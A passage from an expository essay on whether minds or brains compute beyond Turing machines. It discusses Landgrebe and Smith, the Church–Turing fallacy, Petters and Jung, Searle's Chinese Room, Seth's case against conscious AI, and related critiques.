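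A physical theory could do better, because scientists already accept laws that go beyond any finite set of measurements. According to Redden, the theory would have to establish that some process in nature can't take its next step without settling an undecidable question. No such process is known. A theory might instead contain an uncomputable constant, as the physicists Robert Geroch and James Hartle discussed in 1986. If such a theory explained a great deal else, and the first few hundred digits of its constant matched known facts about which programs stop, it would be perverse to ignore it.

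Applying this to brains would also require a theory of how a sense organ reads the constant. If the conjecture about measurement times is right, the reading would be very slow. If a receptor needed two milliseconds for the first binary digit and twice as long for each digit as for the one before, the first forty digits would take about seventy years. A person could therefore read only about forty bits of the constant in a lifetime, and these would fit easily in a table.

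### Coping with a world nobody can model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument from their 2022 book that artificial general intelligence is impossible. The argument involves the senses because it concerns how people manage in their surroundings. They argue that people and their environments are complex systems, which keep evolving, exchange energy with their surroundings and have no fixed set of possible states, so mathematics can model them only partially. People manage anyway, they say, because their bodies are coupled to the world and don't need to calculate what it will do.

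A standard example of coupling is James Watt's governor for steam engines. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Nothing in the mechanism calculates a speed. But a computer with a sensor could do the same job, so this kind of coupling isn't evidence of anything uncomputable.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, divides their case into two arguments. The first concerns coping:

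1. Some complex systems can't be modelled by computation accurately enough for the predictions to be reliable where they matter.
2. People cope.
3. If brains are computers, people cope exactly when they have accurate enough models of some of these systems in their surroundings.
4. So brains are not computers.

Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" means different things in the second and third. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the world would, the second premise is false, because people don't cope that well. They build on flood plains and lose their savings in crashes. If coping means something less demanding, the third premise is false, because computation can be useful without an accurate model of everything, as when a rough forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella.

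The second argument concerns copying a brain in a computer. It starts from the same first premise and adds three more:

5. Brains are themselves systems of this kind.
6. If brains can't be modelled accurately enough, no computer can emulate them faithfully enough.
7. If no computer can emulate them faithfully enough, they are not computers.

Here Simon finds a similar shift in the meaning of "faithfully". A computer might emulate a brain by behaving as some brain of that kind could, or by doing exactly what one particular brain will do. He rejects premise 6 on the first reading and premise 7 on the second. He calls this the argument from synthetic music. A synthesiser can produce convincing violin music without predicting every note of tonight's concert. Failing to match one individual's exact future also proves little. A laptop would still be a computer if its program took its random numbers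 from radioactive decay, even though nobody could predict exactly what it would do.

In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists and deny that they consider the behaviour of complex systems uncomputable once it is known. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. A critic might cite Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is a conjecture, that applying it to a brain would require the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, and that even a perfect simulation would give only one possible course of events.

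The second reply is a strong argument against hoping to copy a particular brain atom by atom, but it concerns what people can find out. A brain could be too complicated for anyone to model and still compute only functions that Turing machines can compute.

Their restatement relies most on "non-ergodic" processes, in which the average over time for one individual differs from the average over many individuals. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, gamblers who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while the typical one has 52 cents. Landgrebe and Smith use this to argue that past data can be a poor guide to the future of a complex system, and they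 warn that real systems are far less regular than the gamble. The warning about past data is sound, but it also applies to people, who have only the past to learn from. A non-ergodic process can still be computable, since a few lines of code can simulate Peters's gamble for any number of rounds.

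## 1998 onwards: What these results do and do not imply about minds

Landgrebe and Smith argue that because brains are difficult to model, no computer could match one. Many more writers have made the opposite mistake of assuming that a Turing machine can imitate a brain, or even that a brain must be a computer, because Turing machines can imitate so many other machines. In 1998, Copeland called this the Church–Turing fallacy.

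### The Church–Turing fallacy

People who commit the fallacy usually argue that a brain is a mechanism, that Church and Turing showed a Turing machine can do whatever a mechanism can, and that a Turing machine can therefore simulate a brain. The second step is wrong because the Church–Turing thesis is about people following step-by-step methods, not about mechanisms in general.

Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, finds what may be the earliest example in a 1951 paper by von Neumann, who held that a finite neural network can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that a computer with enough memory and time can compute any "rule-governed" function. The halting problem is a counterexample to both statements, because "Answer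 1 if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't" is a complete and unambiguous rule that no computer can follow for every program.

The physical Church–Turing thesis doesn't repair the argument in either of the two versions Piccinini distinguishes. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system computes. It applies to a brain only if the brain computes, which is the point in dispute. The bold version covers everything a physical system does, whether or not it is computing. It would apply to stomachs as well as brains, so it couldn't explain how thinking differs from digestion. Piccinini also considers the bold version false, because no Turing machine can produce what a truly random process produces. He is right about single runs of such a process, but a fair coin still doesn't let a machine compute any new function.

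In 1980 the philosopher Judson Webb argued that people, like Turing's clerk, have only finitely many internal states and can tell apart only finitely many states of their surroundings. Piccinini replies that Turing's reason for these limits applies only to someone who is calculating. A clerk who confuses two states will get the sum wrong, but that doesn't show how many states the same person has while asleep or out for a walk. Bekenstein's bound, if it holds, would be a better reason to think the number is finite, but it comes from physics and isn't implied by any result of Church's or Turing's.

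A second mistake is to conclude that a brain is a computer because a computer can simulate it. Computers also simulate the atmosphere, but that doesn't make the atmosphere a computer. Piccinini adds that how closely a model must match its subject depends on the model's purpose. The claim that computers can simulate everything is trivial if any resemblance counts, and false for any system that behaves randomly if the match must be exact. Under either standard, showing that brains compute requires studying how neurons work.

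### Seven additions to a Turing machine

A brain could compute only what Turing machines compute and still be badly described as one. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*, list seven things that the basic Turing machine lacks. They deny that any of the seven makes new functions computable. The last column of this table shows why, using methods from earlier in the story:

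| Addition | Example | What an ordinary machine with input and output ports can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | a program that adapts its answers to earlier requests | keep a record of the requests on its tape |
| Concurrency | many programs exchanging messages | carry out their steps in turn |
| Continuity | an operating system, which never finishes | run forever, as Turing's 1936 machines did |
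| Real time | telling a double-click from two single clicks | count the ticks of a clock signal |
| Richer input | a camera or a thermometer | read the sensor's digits as they arrive |
| Indeterminacy | truly random numbers | list the possible results and their probabilities |
| Self-reflection | a program that examines its own instructions | read a copy of those instructions from its tape |

Petters and Jung argue that all seven add expressive power, a concept they take from the computer scientist Matthias Felleisen. In Felleisen's 1991 account, a feature adds expressive power to a programming language if programmers can't replace each use of it without changing the rest of the program. Suppose a programmer wants to count how many times one routine in a large program runs. In a language with variables that can change, they create a counter and add one line to the routine. In a language without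 them, the program can print the same number, but every routine that might lead to the counted one has to receive the running total and pass it on, so the change spreads through the whole program.

Petters and Jung use the term more loosely, for the processes and structures that people can represent and communicate in a formalism. This lets them include clocks and sensors, but it mixes notation with equipment. A changeable variable makes a program easier to write, while a thermometer supplies information about the room that no rewriting of the program could provide.

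If a deterministic program generates the random numbers for encryption keys, anyone who knows the program and its starting value can work out every key it will ever produce. Attackers have broken into systems this way. A physical source of randomness prevents this, which is an advantage even though it does not involve computing more functions.

Their best point is that formalisms for networks of communicating processes lack the agreement found among definitions of a computable function. Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (1980) and Tony Hoare's Communicating Sequential Processes (1985) are both standard ways of describing such networks. The Church–Turing thesis can't settle whether they are equally expressive, and theorists have no similar thesis that could. A psychologist who models a mind as a network therefore has to choose a formalism carefully, because the choice affects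 what the model can easily describe.

### Catching a ball

Timing is the addition that most obviously affects whether an animal succeeds. A ball thrown at 20 metres a second from 10 metres away arrives in half a second. A catcher who watches it for the first tenth of a second has 0.4 seconds left to work out where to put a hand.

Suppose a two-tape Turing machine can do this calculation in 10,000 steps, and each step takes a millionth of a second. It finishes in a hundredth of a second, which leaves plenty of time to move the hand. A one-tape machine that simulates it may need the square of that number, 100 million steps, which would take 100 seconds. It computes the same function and gives the right position for every throw, but too late to catch the ball. The hand also misses if it closes a twentieth of a second too soon, because the ball is still a metre away.

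So catching requires more than computing positions from images, because the position has to be right at a particular moment. Campero and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Ritchie and Klein that correct timing is part of the task in real-time computing. The steps of a Turing machine, as Turing defined it, have no duration, so whether it meets a deadline is undefined until someone specifies how long a step takes. If each step took three billionths of a second, the one-tape machine would catch the ball.

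This helps explain why brains do so much at once, but it doesn't reveal anything that machines in general can't do. A neuron needs roughly a millisecond for each impulse. If the catcher has three tenths of a second to decide, there is time for about 300 impulses one after another. That is far too few for a 10,000-step calculation done one step at a time, so the brain has to share the work among many neurons.

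A machine that receives a clock signal can also keep track of time easily. If the clock ticks a hundred times a second and a double-click means two clicks within half a second, a finite automaton with about fifty states can recognise a double-click.

### The Chinese Room

Petters and Jung use expressive power to answer an argument that John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the instructions to produce answers so good that the people outside believe someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since the person runs the program without understanding Chinese.

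Petters and Jung accept this for programs that take one input and return one output. They deny that it covers every program, because a program that analyses its own workings might create a kind of internal meaning, and they hold that no Turing machine can do this. They illustrate the analysis by comparing Lisp with Java. A Lisp routine can find out whether it was called with 7 or with 3 + 4, while a Java routine that takes a whole number receives 7 in both cases.

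The languages do differ, but the difference doesn't answer Searle's argument. A Turing machine can run Lisp programs by storing "3 + 4" on its tape as text, which it can inspect before doing the addition. Turing's universal machine works by inspecting the text of a program, and Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain and use its own text. The person in the room could therefore follow a self-analysing program by hand, like any other. If following the other programs gives no understanding, Petters and Jung need to explain why following this one would.

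They suggest that such a program might need special hardware, but they accept that a Turing machine can simulate its elementary steps. The person in the room can't reproduce the timing, however. If a computer carries out a billion steps a second and the person carries out one, an answer that takes the computer a second takes the person almost 32 years. At that speed, nobody could hold a conversation or play catch with the room.

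Searle could reply that working faster wouldn't teach the person any Chinese. Anyone who cites clocks and sensors against him would have to argue that understanding consists partly in responding to the world at the right moment. That view is reasonable, and some philosophers hold something like it, but it doesn't follow from any fact about expressive power.

### Seth on brains and Turing machines

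The same issues now come up in arguments about whether digital computers could be conscious. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Seth argues against it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) and in his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026). He thinks consciousness is more likely to depend on being alive.

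One of his reasons is that much of what brains do lies outside Turing computation. In the 2025 article, he lists the halting problem as uncomputable, along with functions that involve continuous quantities, randomness or extreme sensitivity to starting conditions. He suggests that electromagnetic fields, freely spreading neurotransmitters and fine differences in timing might involve such functions.

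These additions are unlike the halting problem. A Turing machine can't read all of a number with infinitely many digits, but it can calculate half of that number to within a thousandth after reading three decimal places, and it can reach any accuracy by reading more. Chaotic systems require more digits of the starting value, and random ones require probabilities instead of a single answer, but neither has to involve anything uncomputable. No amount of extra reading produces a method that solves the halting problem for every program. The theorems about coins and noise make uncomputable functions in the brain even harder to find, because chance with computable probabilities adds none and noise erases the fine digits that might hold them.

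Seth accepts more of this than his list suggests. He writes that computers can approximate continuous processes and can reproduce random ones statistically, though not any particular instance. In a footnote he says his arguments are compatible with the modest physical thesis and he finds only the bold one unconvincing. So he neither claims nor needs to claim that brains solve the halting problem.

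His better arguments concern how brains work and what they are made of. An algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two of its steps, but a living cell can't pause because it has to keep repairing itself. Brains also lack the clean division between software and hardware found in computers. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a silicon replacement that fired at the same times for the same reasons would need a metabolism too. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it in an enormous number of places.

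None of the theorems about computable functions counts against these arguments. Even a proof that a Turing machine can compute every function a brain computes would leave open whether computing those functions is enough for consciousness.

Seth also argues that a simulation is not the thing simulated, since a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. One reply, in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator does add. Seth's essay already allows for this, because he makes an exception for anything that is itself a computation. The two sides therefore agree about rain and addition but disagree about which of them consciousness resembles, and neither example can settle that question.

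The positive side of his case is weaker. A post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, reports how the philosopher Leonard Dung set it out:

1. Only living systems can have a certain feature.
2. Consciousness requires that feature.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

Seth proposes several candidates for the feature, including metabolism-like self-maintenance and the regulation of the body. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects to the first premise, arguing that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. Matthias Michel objects to the second. People keep breathing and digesting under general anaesthesia, so the processes that keep a body alive don't distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. This means the processes aren't sufficient for consciousness,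 but they could still be necessary, just as a lamp needs power to light but can be switched off while it has power. Seth would then need a reason to think they are necessary, and his critics say he hasn't given one. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about biological views in general, saying that their supporters often leave it unclear which property computers lack, or why it matters. Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view.

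### Functions, methods and materials

Campero and colleagues classify these disputes using three levels of description adapted from the vision scientist David Marr. An objection to digital consciousness may concern which functions a system computes, how it computes them, or what it is made of. For example, two programs can sort the same list, one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are out of order and the other by splitting the list, sorting the halves and merging them. They compute the same function by different methods, and either can run on chips made of different materials.

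The scheme also grades how much each objection would prove. Some objections count against computational functionalism but leave digital consciousness possible, some make it unlikely in practice, and some rule it out. Several of the arguments above fit in as follows:

| Objection | Level | If it is right, digital consciousness is |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness depends on chaotic coupling that no computer can reproduce (Landgrebe and Smith) | functions | impossible |
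| Consciousness needs parts that really work at the same time | methods | still possible |
| Consciousness depends on physical timing | methods | still possible |
| Consciousness needs analogue processing | methods | impossible |
| Consciousness is bound up with the regulation of a living body (Seth) | physical make-up | unlikely |

These theorems bear directly only on the first row, and even there the label no longer fits perfectly, because Landgrebe and Smith now deny that they consider a complex system uncomputable once its equations are known. Seth's remarks about continuous and random processes could belong at any level. The theorems give good reason to doubt that brains compute uncomputable functions, if that is what he means, but they don't address whether digital steps are the wrong method or silicon the wrong material.

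No theorem resolves the puzzle in the row about timing. Campero and colleagues quote Derek Shiller, who asks what would happen if someone paused a conscious program halfway through an experience and restarted it a thousand years later. Would the experience last a thousand years, or would the program notice nothing? The program's output is the same with or without the pause, so the function it computes doesn't settle the question. Someone who thinks physical time matters could require the program to run at a certain speed, which a digital computer can do. Campero and colleagues therefore treat timing as more a refinement of computational functionalism than a refutation of it.

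Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), a larger group that includes Seth and several people from Google DeepMind, have since divided the subject more finely. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, they use five levels: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the whole organism, and the organism together with its environment. They treat claims about materials as restrictions that can apply at several levels. In their worked examples, the probability that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranges from below 1% to about 80%. They warn that this range only illustrates how much depends on the assumptions. Much of the spread comes from different estimates of how likely each level is to be the one that matters, and computability theory does not help with those estimates.

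### A small part that follows no algorithm

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands cautiously make a bolder suggestion than Seth's. They accept that most of what living things do is regular enough for a Turing machine to model, since an organism that responded inconsistently would not survive long. But they conjecture that life or mind may also exploit some physical process that follows no algorithm and whose influence is small enough not to disrupt the organism's other processes.

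Their test case is agency, the capacity to decide, at least partly, what one does next. If every process in a brain is computable, they argue, each state follows from earlier states and inputs by a fixed rule. There would then be no point at which anyone could make a decision, and our experience of deciding would be false. They reject both the claim that brains are more powerful than Turing machines and the claim that they are less powerful, because both assume that everything a mind does is computation.

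The argument confuses being computable with being determined. A machine that copies its output from a star whose flashes encode the answers to the halting problem produces an uncomputable output, but the star fixes every step, so the machine is no freer than a clock. A machine that tosses a fair coin has steps that aren't fixed in advance, yet it computes no function that a deterministic machine can't. If fixed rules threaten agency, they do so whether or not they are computable. Chance removes the fixed rule, but it is hard to see how a random disturbance in someone's brain would make the resulting choice more their own.

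Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also describe an experiment in which Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design analogue circuits that steered a robot by sight. The search adjusted the size of individual transistors on a chip and the connections between them, and kept what worked. The resulting controllers were small and effective, but they worked less well on another chip, or even elsewhere on the same chip, because they relied on tiny electrical peculiarities of the place where they had evolved. Simplified circuits and algorithms based on a detailed analysis failed to reproduce their behaviour.

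If evolution exploits the physical details of neurons in the same way, a model that leaves them out may fail too. This supports Seth's doubts about replacing neurons with silicon. It doesn't show that the missing details are uncomputable, since a model can also fail because it omits computable details that matter. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands say only that they find it difficult to imagine how anyone could separate the circuit's behaviour from its material and show it to be computable.

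Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are more persuasive about scientific method. Researchers test ideas about the mind by building formal models, which in practice are algorithms. The success of these models is therefore weaker evidence that everything in the mind is computable than it seems. A small uncomputable influence would probably look like unexplained noise, and researchers would average it away. Recordings alone can't reveal such an influence, so the conjecture needs a theory of the process that produces it, which Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands don't yet have.
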